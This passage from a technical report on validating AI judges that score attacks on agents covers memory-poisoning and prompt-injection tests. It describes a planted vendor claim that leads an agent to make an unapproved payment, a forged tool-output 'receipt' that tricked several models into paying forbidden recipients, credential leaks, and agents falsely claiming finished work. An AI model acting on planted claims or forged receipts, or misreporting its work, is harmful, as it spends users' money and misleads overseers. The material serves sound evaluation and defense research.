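Merging labels helps, but it discards information that a team may want. For the invoice, it would be better to split the planted instruction into parts and label separately whether the agent paid Northgate, whether it paid more than $500, and whether it skipped the request for approval. The payment record shows the first two, and the third leaves much less room for interpretation than whether the attack succeeded.

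### Counting unclear cases as negative

A common shortcut is to treat every unclear case as negative. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining hypotheses, counts an error as present only if both human raters flag it independently, and calls the result a conservative reference.

Counting an error only when both raters flag it can make a judge look less precise than it is. Suppose each rater independently spots 90% of real errors. Both will flag only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. If there are 100 real errors and a judge flags all of them and nothing else, 19 of its correct flags will count as false alarms, and its precision will appear to be 81% instead of 100%. The rule does remove nearly all the raters' own false alarms, so it makes sense when a false alarm is much worse than a missed error.

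The effect is larger when the cases are unclear. In a hypothetical set of 200 Northgate runs, 40 are clear successes for the attacker, 20 are unclear and 140 are clear failures. A judge flags only the 40 clear successes and 10 of the unclear runs.

| How the 20 unclear runs count | Attack success rate, by people | Judge's precision | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 20% | 80% | 100% |
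| As successes | 30% | 100% | 83% |
| Not at all | 22% | 100% | 100% |

The judge's verdicts are the same in all three rows, so the rule alone determines whether the judge seems to flag too much, miss attacks or be perfect. The word-matching program in MemPoison shows the same effect with real data. Its precision is 73% when answers that people found ambiguous count as errors, and 96% when those answers are left out.

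Counting unclear cases as negative can also make a defense look more effective than it is. Suppose a filter turns 20 of the 40 clear successes into partial ones, where the agent pays $500 and asks about the rest. Under this rule, the attack success rate falls from 20% to 10%, as if the filter had completely stopped those 20 attacks. If partial payments counted as successes, the rate would stay at 30%.

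For verdicts on dependence, the bias also affects some attacks more than others. Raters are rarely in doubt about a planted demand to send money to a stranger, but they often are about a planted claim about a real supplier. If they mark every doubtful case as independent of the attack, they will undercount the successes of the attacks that blend in best. A comparison would then make the crude attack look more dangerous, even if replays would show the opposite. A fairer report would give the share of unclear cases separately, along with the success rate when all of them count as failures and when all of them count as successes. For the invented runs above, those rates are 20% and 30%.

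### When more than one label is defensible

Some cases stay doubtful however carefully people read them, because the rating instructions allow more than one interpretation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines validating an LLM judge on such cases. Usually, each rater must choose a single label. In the paper's alternative, each rater marks every label that seems reasonable, and these labels form a "response set".

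Making raters choose a single label can change which judge a team picks. In an invented example, an agent makes a partial payment in 30 of 100 runs. Raters consider both "success" and "failure" reasonable for these runs, but they all choose "success" when allowed only one label. A strict judge labels the other 70 runs correctly but labels the partial payments "failure", so it agrees with the raters 70% of the time. A careless judge gets 14 of the 70 clear runs wrong but labels the partial payments "success", so it agrees 86% of the time and the team picks it. If raters had been able to mark both labels as reasonable, the strict judge would have scored 100% and the careless one still 86%.

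Guerdan and colleagues compared selecting judges using single labels with selecting them using response sets, on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. In the largest gap they found, the judge selected using single labels performed 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. The gap arose because people and models settle doubtful cases differently when they have to choose one label, so a judge's agreement with people can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its accuracy on clear cases.

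Response sets work well for questions of definition, such as whether a partial payment is a success, but less well for questions of dependence. Two raters may reasonably list both the email and the user's remark as possible causes, but a replay may then show that only the email mattered. A judge that named the remark would match the raters' response set and still be wrong, even though the set fairly described the transcript. Raters may also accept too many labels, and if they accept every label for every hard case, any answer a judge gives on those cases will count as correct.

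A more recent study, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), compares judges with people when raters disagree. The researchers reanalyzed human ratings of code summaries, code readability, and commit messages, which are programmers' notes about a change. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with graded scores and any number of raters.

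In one comparison, GPT-4 and six people rated how well 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's alpha with the median human score was 0.63, while the people's alpha with one another was 0.40. This gap overstates GPT-4's advantage, because a median of six scores smooths out individual quirks and only GPT-4 was compared with a median. When the researchers compared each person's scores with the median of the other five, the human alpha rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

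Looking only at disputed items is also misleading. These items are the ones the raters disagreed on, so the raters' agreement is bound to be low, but an outsider's scores aren't constrained in the same way. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than the human baseline. But when He and colleagues treated one human rater as the judge and selected items on which the other two disagreed, that person led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same items was smaller. Over all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the matched human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each did better than those older judges in at most four of nine comparisons.

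Only three experts labeled the memory attacks, which is too few for this kind of test. He and colleagues require at least four raters, because removing one of three leaves two, who have no majority when they disagree. The judge's agreement with individual experts can still be estimated. If half of the labels were positive, two experts agreed on about 86% of all labels. A judge that matches the majority on 93% to 95% of labels would then match an average individual expert on 86% to 91%, depending on whether its errors fall on unanimous or split votes. The judge would therefore agree with an expert at most about five percentage points more often than another expert does, and possibly no more often.

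He and colleagues propose a single score that runs from 0 for random scoring to 1 for the level of human agreement, and gives disputed items less weight. The most disputed commit messages made up half the items in the comparison above but received 17% of the weight. This keeps noisy labels from dominating the result. For memory attacks, though, many disputed runs would be ones where an honest remark supports the same act as the planted claim, so the score would barely reflect how the judge handles the attacks that look most like ordinary business.

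## A payment agent: verdicts checked against executed actions

For attacks that aim to move money, researchers can check a judge against executed payments instead of human labels. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) scored attacks on a payment agent from its executed tool calls in September 2026, then measured how well two judges matched that record. Each attack took place within one conversation and did not involve stored memories.

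### Real attacks on a simulated bank

In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, people tried to trick a simulated bank's agent into making payments its policy forbade. Uchibeke kept 4,371 attempts from 1,128 sessions and replayed each one under the policy the attacker had originally faced. The replays tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Level | Whom the agent may pay | Attacks | Runs with a payment request |
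|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | 709 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three named recipients | 938 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One named recipient, within limits | 578 | 0.1% |
| 4 | One named recipient, within limits and with an audit code | 1,293 | 79.4% |
| 5 | Nobody | 853 | 25.3% |

The models received either the attacker's final message alone or the whole sequence of messages. In half of the planned runs, an authorization program also checked every transfer against the policy and blocked forbidden ones. The request rates in the table come from runs without this program. In all, 225,964 runs finished. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the authorization program, but the score depends only on executed tool calls, and most of the data are public.

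At Levels 2 to 4, a run counts as a violation if a payment went through to a recipient the policy did not permit. This happened in 140 of 76,842 runs without the program and in none of the 69,297 runs with it.

At Level 4, the agent requested a payment in 79.4% of runs, but a forbidden recipient got money in only 25 of 34,972, or 0.07%. Nearly all the other payments went to the approved recipient, as the agent's instructions allowed. A benchmark that counted every request as a successful attack would therefore report a success rate of 79.4% for the same runs.

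### What one judge missed

The two judges, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok 4.6, read each transcript, but their verdicts could not change the score. On the 222,400 runs that both judged, they agreed with a kappa of 0.772. Grok found 99.1% of the recorded payments and raised 3 false alarms. Mistral found 64.4%, missing 3,356, and raised 139 false alarms.

Uchibeke doesn't say which payments Mistral missed, but the published counts narrow down the possibilities. If 3,356 is 35.6% of the total, the total is about 9,430. Levels 2 to 4 account for only 140 of these payments and Level 5 for 5,362, so the remaining 3,900 or so must be from Level 1. The paper calls the whole group "confirmed unpermitted transfers", although the Level 1 policy permits payments to anyone.

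Mistral can't have missed many payments at Level 1, because it agreed almost perfectly with Grok there (a kappa of 0.991) and Grok missed very few payments overall. Even if Mistral missed all 140 payments at Levels 2 to 4, at least 3,000 of its misses came from Level 5, where it caught 37% to 44% of the payments. That would give the two judges a kappa of about 0.51 at Level 5, close to the 0.521 that Uchibeke reports.

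At Level 5, the agent is not allowed to pay anyone, but its prompt tells it to call the payment tool, with the assurance that a guard will intercept the call. Without the authorization program, there was no guard. Of the 5,362 payments that went through, 3,683 went to the bank's own addresses. Mistral's verdicts may rest on the factual error that the guard had stopped the payments, or on the defensible view that a bank paying itself is not a successful attack. Uchibeke has not released the judge prompts and did not finish a planned human check of about 300 runs, so the reason is unknown.

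The 64.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how well Mistral recognizes attacks. Without the permitted Level 1 payments, its recall would be around 40%, but that figure would almost entirely reflect Level 5. The 140 payments at Levels 2 to 4 are the clearest violations, and the paper gives no separate recall for them. The judges' kappa of 0.167 at Level 3 also makes their disagreement look worse than it is. Only 13 of the 15,969 Level 3 runs without the program contained a payment request, and two judges would get the same kappa if they each flagged six runs, with one in common.

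Grok's result shows that a recent judge can nearly match the record of executed actions. The authorization program blocked every payment in 4,960 Level 5 runs, and Grok mistook almost none of these blocked payments for completed ones, so it evidently had and used the information it needed. But a program can read the same fact from the log with very little computation, while the two judges used 47% of all the tokens in the study.

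### The forged receipt

Without the authorization program, replaying whole conversations produced 130 violations at Levels 2 to 4, compared with 10 when only the final messages were replayed. One family of attacks accounts for most of the difference.

| Kind of attack | Final message only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Injected data in JSON, a format programs use | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
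| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| All others | 4 of 18,255 | 5 of 17,669 |

In 103 attempts from eight sessions, the attacker typed a message imitating the output of the bank's recipient-verification tool, as if the tool had already approved the payee. This trick produced 111 of the 130 violations in whole conversations and worked on seven of the 14 models. Without it, there were 19 violations in whole conversations and 9 with final messages alone. That difference could easily be chance, because all 140 violations came from 24 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Uchibeke takes this as a reason to report multi-turn results by technique, because a single trick can account for most of the average.

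The comparison is also uneven because the forged-receipt group includes 1,441 whole-conversation runs but only 532 final-message runs (38 attempts on 14 models). Probably only 38 of the 103 final messages contained the forged text, so replaying the others alone would have removed the attack itself as well as the conversation around it.

Like the planted claim about Northgate, the forged receipt leads the agent to treat the payment as already checked. The receipt could also mislead a judge reading the transcript, though Uchibeke doesn't report whether it misled either judge. The authorization program can't make that mistake, because it compares the recipient with the list and doesn't use the conversation.

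### Canary strings

A leaked password leaves no payment record, but researchers can make the leak just as easy to detect by planting canary strings, which are unique made-up values. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a judge for their office assistant, but for agents that work on a user's computer, they put these strings in the configuration and credential files. The agents could read these files for their work but were not supposed to reveal the values. A program then searched for the strings in each agent's answer, in any files it wrote and in the log of its tool calls, because an agent can leave a password out of its answer and still write it to a file.

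The researchers used 20 ordinary programming tasks. In one example, the agent writes a script that checks whether a service is running and saves a note about it. In a later session, it follows the note and exposes credentials. The researchers repeated the tasks with 0, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated material in memory. The violation rate rose with the amount of material in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's rate leveled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on the other, a difference of about four of the 20 tasks.

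Because the strings are unique, a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It shows that the value reached a place where the researchers had decided it should not be. Whether that did harm depends on the place. A password in a tool-call log may mean only that the agent used it to log in to the service it was checking, so it would help to report the three places separately. A match also doesn't show whether memory contributed; the evidence for that comes from running the same tasks with different amounts of memory.

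The method works because the program has the exact secret. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secret codes in models and tested a detector that was given only the codes' format. It flagged 11,400 outputs, but 4,974 contained the wrong code, so its precision was 56%. They also point out that checking the output alone doesn't show where the content came from. If the user had typed the secret into the request, an agent that repeated it would still be counted as leaking.

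Exact matching misses anything the agent rewords, and how much it misses depends on the kind of private content that can leak. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) labeled 200 outputs by hand in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*. Private content leaked with an exact match in 88 of them and in a usable form without an exact match in another 12, so the recall of exact matching was 88%. In *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), the recall of canary matching was 8%. Many of the private facts were statements in ordinary language, such as medical details, and not all of them carried a canary. Also searching for known formats, such as card numbers, raised recall to 18%. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small judge model from 2024, had a recall of 93% and a precision of 94% on the same 1,000 passages.

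### What an executed action leaves open

A payment to an approved recipient can still result from an attack. Uchibeke stresses that the list shows where the money went, not whether the person asking was entitled to it or had manipulated the agent. Northgate is a real supplier and would probably be on the office's list, so checking recipients would not flag the $2,000 payment. To catch the violation, the program must check for a recorded approval before any payment over $500.

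A check can also miss an agent that follows only part of the attacker's instruction. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested another program that blocks forbidden tool calls. In 288 attacked banking runs, no money reached the attacker's account, and the attack success rate was zero. But in 8 of those runs, the agent sent the injected payment to someone the account had paid before, which the policy allowed. The success rate didn't count these runs, even though the attack had changed what the agent did with the user's money.

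An executed action also does not show which earlier turn produced it. At Level 5 in Uchibeke's test, 51.6% of the payments in whole-conversation replays went out on the first turn. The agent's prompt included an instruction to call the payment tool, so many of these payments may not have needed an attack. Only a replay with a harmless request could show how many depended on the attacker.

Some harms, such as the hotel recommendation that Yang and colleagues planted, involve no action that a program could look up. A program can search the agent's answer for the hotel's name, but the agent might be warning the user against the hotel. Bad financial advice is even harder to detect this way, because it may not contain any particular word to search for.

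### Dividing the work between checks and judges

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes checks on the state of an agent's environment as reliable but hard to extend to new kinds of risk, and finds that most benchmarks use judges. A benchmark can use both, with a program to check what the records show and a judge to interpret the rest.

| Result of the attack | What a program can check | What is left for a judge |
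|---|---|---|
| Planted claim stored in memory | The exact text | Reworded versions |
| Payment without approval | Payment and approval records | Whether something the user wrote amounts to approval |
| Leaked password | The exact string, and where it appears | Whether the agent had a legitimate reason to use it there |
| Leaked medical detail | Exact wording and known codes | Paraphrases and hints |
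| Slanted recommendation | Whether the answer names the product | Whether the answer favors it |

A judge can make avoidable errors when it is given questions that a program can answer. Advani also tested judges on bare sequences of tool calls, where some agents had claimed success without changing anything. The judges tended to take long, complicated sequences as a sign of completed work. GPT-4o did best with a checklist that covered runs containing only read requests, but it still scored 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. A program can count the calls that change something.

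*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses fixed checks for violations that tool arguments or changed files can confirm, and a judge for those that require interpreting the request or the content. Only executed actions count, and the violation rate excludes runs that the judge can't resolve unless they contain a confirmed violation. The judge doesn't see which experimental condition a run belongs to or the extra instructions the agent retrieved. This avoids a weakness of the office assistant test, whose judge saw retrieved memory only in the memory condition, but it also means the judge can't assess whether the retrieved text influenced the action.

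*SABER* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if either the program or the judge flags it, and the judge can't overrule the program. This rule keeps every violation the program confirms, but it also keeps all the judge's false alarms. Suppose the payment records show 20 violations in 1,000 Northgate runs, and a judge wrongly flags 3% of the other 980. The combined count would be about 49, more than twice the true number, so a paper should report confirmed and judge-only violations separately.

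*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) reports how often the judge rates a run safe when a script has found concrete harm, which reveals some of the judge's misses without human labels. The judge can also help distinguish an agent that resisted the attack from one that failed before reaching it, because a script that inspects only the final state gives the same result for both. If the office agent crashes before turn 5, no payment goes out, but the run is no evidence that the agent would have asked for approval.

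For leaks, *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports exact matches alongside a judge's verdicts and treats neither as ground truth. Memory attacks need the same records at more stages. *MemSecBench* (2026) saves tool events, memory snapshots and file changes, but a fixed program decides only one of its checkpoints. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is also one of the three models that run the agents, judges the others. Other researchers could use the saved records to replace some of its verdicts with programmed checks without repeating the attacks.

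## How to validate a judge for memory attacks

A team should validate a judge before using it to count attacks in the Northgate test. The team should decide, in this order, what to ask the judge, which runs to test it on, who labels those runs, and how to allow for the judge's errors. The order matters because no later calculation can make up for a vague question or for labels that cover only flagged runs.

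### Ask one question at a time

The judge should answer the questions about storage, retrieval, action and dependence separately, with "unclear" as a possible answer to each. The wording should leave little room for interpretation. For example, the action question could be whether the agent paid more than $500 without a recorded approval, and the dependence question could be whether it would have been less likely to pay without the planted claim.

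A program should handle any question that can be answered from the records. If the judge answers each question separately, the team may find that it reliably recognizes a reworded note but is poor at naming causes. The team can then use only the reliable verdicts.

The prompt for the office assistant's judge asked it to decide, in one response, whether the reply was safe, what kind of violation it contained, and whether and how memory had caused it. For each violation it attributed to memory, the judge also had to write what the agent would have done without that memory. This was a guess, because the judge had not seen the answer produced without memory. The written rubric of Al-Tawaha and colleagues handles this better. It treats matching text as evidence of how memory contributed, and relies on a second run without memory to test whether the reply depended on it.

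Narrow questions also work for checking what an answer should leave out. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham et al., 2026) tested whether assistants keep up with changes in what users tell them. It split the grading into yes-or-no criteria, some for current information the answer must include and others for outdated information it must leave out. The majority vote of three judges agreed with people on 88.3% of these criteria.

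*ConMem*, a method for deciding whether an assistant should store a given memory, judges whether an answer is good separately from whether the memory changed it. For each candidate memory, a model writes three future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it is irrelevant, and one where using it would be risky, perhaps because the request concerns someone else. The assistant answers each request with and without the memory. A quality judge sees the two answers in random order and picks the better one, without knowing what the memory says or which answer used it. An auditor, which sees the memory, decides whether it changed the answer. The memory is credited only if the auditor attributes the change to it and the quality judge prefers the answer that used it.

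The researchers tested this on 1,079 memories that users had marked as worth storing or not. The average F1 score for the two decisions was 65.3% with both judges, 59.9% without the quality judge and 52.4% without the auditor. These scores measure how well the system predicts what users want stored, not whether the auditor's attributions are correct. Users objected to 31 memories because the assistant had applied them in the wrong context, and the system rejected only 4 of these.

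For memory attacks, a harm judge could receive the user's rules and the agent's action but not the planted claim. Its input would then have the same form with and without the attack, unlike the input to the office assistant's judge. A separate auditor would receive the replays and decide whether the action depended on the planted claim.

### Build runs whose cause is known

To measure how often the judge is wrong about whether an action depended on the planted memory, the team needs runs whose cause it knows without having to infer it from the transcript. It can run the agent 20 times with the vendor's claim in memory and 20 times without it, keeping the $500 rule and the user's honest remark in both sets. If the agent pays without asking in 18 of the runs with the claim and only one of the runs without it, the claim clearly affects whether the agent asks.

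Replays show how often the agent pays, but not what caused each payment. Suppose the agent pays in 90% of runs with the claim and 10% without it, and the claim never prevents a payment. Then one in nine of the paying runs with the claim would have ended in a payment anyway, but the replays can't show which ones. The best test cases are therefore scenarios where the agent almost never pays without the claim and almost always pays with it. The team should label other scenarios "unclear" or compare the judge's verdicts with the measured rate.

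Cases in which the claim had no effect are harder to build. If the agent pays 85% of the time both with and without the claim, 100 runs of each still leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the difference. Runs in a fresh session where the agent never retrieved the note are easier, since the log rules out the note as a cause. But a judge could get these right just by checking the log, so the set also needs some cases where the agent retrieved the note and it had no effect.

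The planted claims should vary in wording, and some harmless entries should imitate their style, so that the judge can't score well by recognizing a template. The team should also set aside part of the collection while adjusting the judge's prompt, and measure error rates only on that part.

### Add near misses

The office assistant's judge made most of its mistakes on replies that looked like violations, such as one that repeated a patient's name from the incoming email. A random sample may contain few such cases, so the team should write some.

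| Run | Claim stored | Claim retrieved | Paid without approval | Violation depended on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never retrieves the claim and loses track of the $500 rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The agent retrieves the claim but asks for approval | Yes | Yes | No | No violation |
| The agent retrieves the claim, but a manager has approved the invoice | Yes | Yes | No | No violation |
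| The user's request also says that Northgate is pre-approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Replays decide |
| Memory says only that Northgate sends invoices by email | No | No | Yes | No |

A judge that assumes an action depended on a memory just because the memory was stored fails on the first row, and one that counts every payment to Northgate as a successful attack fails on the third. The team should report results on these near misses separately from results on ordinary runs, because near misses are harder to judge and their error rates would distort estimates of how often the attack works.

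### Label flagged and unflagged runs

For that estimate, the team needs human labels on ordinary runs, including ones the judge did not flag. At least three people should label each run independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. They should be able to mark more than one answer as defensible.

Human annotators also miss faults. The two annotators who labeled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.61. Zhang and colleagues found that in seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a real fault. If the team treats such labels as the truth, it will count a false alarm when the judge finds a fault the annotator missed. The team's annotators should discuss their disagreements, but the team should keep the original labels so that it can report how often the annotators disagreed.

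Labeling a larger share of the flagged runs than of the unflagged ones saves effort, but the team then has to weight the results. In the earlier example of 1,000 Northgate runs, the judge's estimated recall was 75% with weighting, while the raw counts would have given 97% (60 out of 62).

The weighted counts also give an attack success rate of 8% (80 successes in 1,000 runs). The uncertainty comes mostly from the unflagged runs, where people found 2 successful attacks in a sample of 90. The true share of successful attacks among unflagged runs could plausibly be between 0.6% and 7.7%, which puts the overall success rate between about 6.5% and 13%.

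### Correct the flagged rate

If a team already knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true success rate from the judge's verdicts alone. Besides recall, it needs the judge's specificity, which is the share of truly negative cases that the judge leaves unflagged (one minus the false-positive rate). The runs that the judge flags are the successes it catches plus the failures it wrongly flags:

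flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The office assistant's judge flagged 33.6% of the answers given with memory, while the annotator found 20.7% unsafe. The table shows two corrections to the 33.6% figure.

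| Where the error rates come from | Recall | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with memory | 0.989 | 0.835 | 20.7% |
| Answers without memory | 0.952 | 0.955 | 32.0% |

The first result necessarily matches the annotator's, because the error rates come from the same 855 answers. A team would get the second result if it validated the judge on an agent without memory and assumed that the error rates carried over, and in that case the correction removes hardly any of the error.

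Borrowed error rates do even more damage to comparisons. If the same recall and specificity go into the formula for two conditions, most of it cancels and

corrected gap = measured gap / (recall + specificity − 1)

The denominator is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so this correction always widens the gap and never reverses its sign. For the office assistant, the gap was 11 points by the annotator's labels and 20.2 by the judge's. Correcting both conditions with the no-memory error rates raises the judge's gap to 22.3 points, which is even further from the annotator's.

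Fiedler (2026) found a more extreme case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction's denominator, Youden's J, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed this confident error, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

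Fiedler recommends reporting J for every condition, with a confidence interval for the difference. For the office assistant, J was 0.82 with memory and 0.91 without, a difference of 0.08 with an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.14, so this check would have given a warning. A judge can still distort a comparison when J is similar across conditions. Suppose it has 95% recall and 85% specificity on one attack, and 85% recall and 95% specificity on another. J is 0.80 for both, but if each attack succeeds 10% of the time, the measured success rates are 23% for the first and 13% for the second. The team should therefore publish recall and specificity for each agent, memory system, attack and defense that it compares.

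### When the judge flags nothing

The ordering agent's gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which reviewers had confirmed 23 faults. When the flagged rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative, so the formula gives an estimate of no faults however many there are. A judge that never flags anything has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the denominator is also zero and any true fault rate would fit the data.

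Zero flags are informative only if other labels have shown that the judge catches the cases it should flag, and no labels had shown this for the gate. Zero flags in 100 conversations would mean a flagged rate of at most about 3.7%, but if the judge's recall were 50%, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

The formula can also give a negative rate when the judge flags fewer cases than its false-positive rate predicts. The team should then report zero and the upper end of the confidence interval.

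Recall and the flagged rate must also be measured over the same unit, such as single turns or single runs. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate with a recall of about 20% reported faults in 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%. They call this only an order-of-magnitude estimate, partly because they measured recall over recurring fault patterns, but the formula requires recall over single turns. Similarly, if a team counts an attack scenario as caught when the judge flags any of its 20 runs, it can't combine that recall with the share of single runs flagged.

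### Confidence intervals and label budgets

A corrected rate is uncertain because the team judged a limited number of runs and because it estimated the error rates from a limited number of labels. Let p be the flagged rate among n judged runs, r the recall measured on m₁ labeled successes, s the specificity measured on m₀ labeled failures, and θ the corrected rate. The standard error is the square root of

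[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r + s − 1)²

and the 95% interval is θ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an adjusted version that behaves better in small samples.)

Suppose the office assistant's judge scored 10,000 more answers with memory and again flagged 33.6%. Correcting that figure with the error rates estimated from the 855 labeled answers gives 20.7%, plus or minus 2.9 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so judging another 10,000 answers would hardly reduce it.

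The 855 human labels alone would give 20.7% plus or minus 2.7 points, which is slightly more precise. The correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores how many of the labeled answers were unsafe. This judge makes too many errors for the extra verdicts to make up for that lost information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that human labels alone would also have been more precise than the correction for all seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. On an easier benchmark, the correction was more precise even with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

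The number of labels needed varies widely. In an example from the same paper, about 200 labels bring the full width of the interval below 10 percentage points. The judge in that example flags 30% of cases and has a specificity of 70%, so the corrected rate is zero, and the interval is short partly because it cannot extend below zero. If the judge flagged 50% of cases, the corrected rate would be 33%, and an interval 10 points wide would require nearly 900 labels.

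Measuring recall takes many labeled runs when successful attacks are rare. To estimate a recall of about 90% to within 5 points, the team needs around 140 successful attacks. If 5% of attacks succeed, that requires a random sample of about 2,800 runs. Labeling more of the runs the judge flagged improves the estimate of precision but doesn't reveal the successes it missed. The team can reduce the labeling by adding runs in which payment records have already confirmed a violation, provided they resemble the successes the judge will score later. When successes are rare, specificity usually affects the measured success rate more than recall does, so most of the labels should go to failed attacks.

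These formulas treat runs as independent, but 20 runs of one scenario are not 20 separate pieces of evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole groups. GPT-5.4 had compared 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of 82 scientific papers to find similar ones, and 164 labeled pairs supplied its error rates. To get an interval, the researchers:

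1. drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the flagged rate;
2. drew new values for recall and specificity to reflect the limited number of labels;
3. applied the Rogan–Gladen formula;
4. repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results.

For memory attacks, the team should resample scenarios instead of papers. If several labeled runs come from the same scenario, it should resample the labeled runs by scenario too.

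### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes fuller use of the human labels. In its simplest form, it subtracts the judge's average error on the labeled runs from its flagged rate on the many unlabeled ones. In the example above, the judge's flagged rate on the 855 labeled answers is 12.9 percentage points too high, so the estimate is 33.6 − 12.9, or 20.7%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

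estimate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (flagged rate in the unlabeled runs − flagged rate in the labeled sample)

The team chooses λ to make the interval as narrow as possible. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and a value near 1 suits a very accurate judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that even the simple form has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labeled cases are a random sample of the whole. Their formulas give these intervals for the example with 855 labels and 10,000 further verdicts:

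| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 20.7% ± 2.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 20.7% ± 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20.7% ± 2.5 points |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.56) | 20.7% ± 2.0 points |

PPI++ is the best choice if the team can label a random sample of the runs it wants to score, but it is a bad way to reuse old labels. Suppose the rate of unsafe answers falls to 5% while the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. The judge will flag 20.6%, and subtracting the old correction of 12.9 points gives 7.8%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 5% because it does not assume that the old and new runs have the same rate of unsafe answers. If the judge's error rates have also changed, neither method works without new labels.

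PPI++ also cannot fully make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, and its interval of 6 to 24 excluded that value. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases rather than looking for the method with the most favorable result.

### Can the judge replace a rater?

Instead of adjusting for a judge's errors, a team may want to know whether the judge is good enough to replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a test for this. At least three human raters label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one rater at a time and checks, item by item, whether that rater or the judge agrees better with the remaining raters, with ties counting for both. The judge beats a rater if its share of wins is significantly higher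 than the rater's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. It passes if it beats at least half of the raters. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested, all from the time of GPT-4o, passed with at least one prompt.

Because of that allowance, the basic test is unsuitable when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose three people agree that 5 of 100 attacks succeeded, and a program labels every attack a failure. The program does as well as each person on 95 attacks and worse on 5. With an allowance of 10 points, it passes without having found a single successful attack. A team scoring memory attacks should use the variant that Calderon and colleagues offer for imbalanced labels.

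A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), avoids the problem. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. The judge passes if the results clearly show that replacing a person raises disagreement by no more than 10%. The program that always prints "failure" would not pass, because it would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

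Each item still needs at least three labels, but they can come from different people. This helps with long agent logs because each rater can read only a limited number. Omar and colleagues tried 18 judges on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). This rose to 95 (47%) when each judge used the best of several prompts, though choosing the prompt after seeing the results will have turned some near failures into passes. About 100 items were often enough. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little consensus for the judge to match.

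Neither test can validate a judge's verdicts on dependence if the human labels come from reading transcripts, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the raters will pass. The team should compare those verdicts with the results of replays.

### Panels of judges and repeated runs

Running a judge twice is an easy way to find unstable verdicts. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), a comparison of memory designs, used GPT-4o mini to mark agents' answers right or wrong. Four judges then marked 595 of the answers again, half of which GPT-4o mini had marked right.

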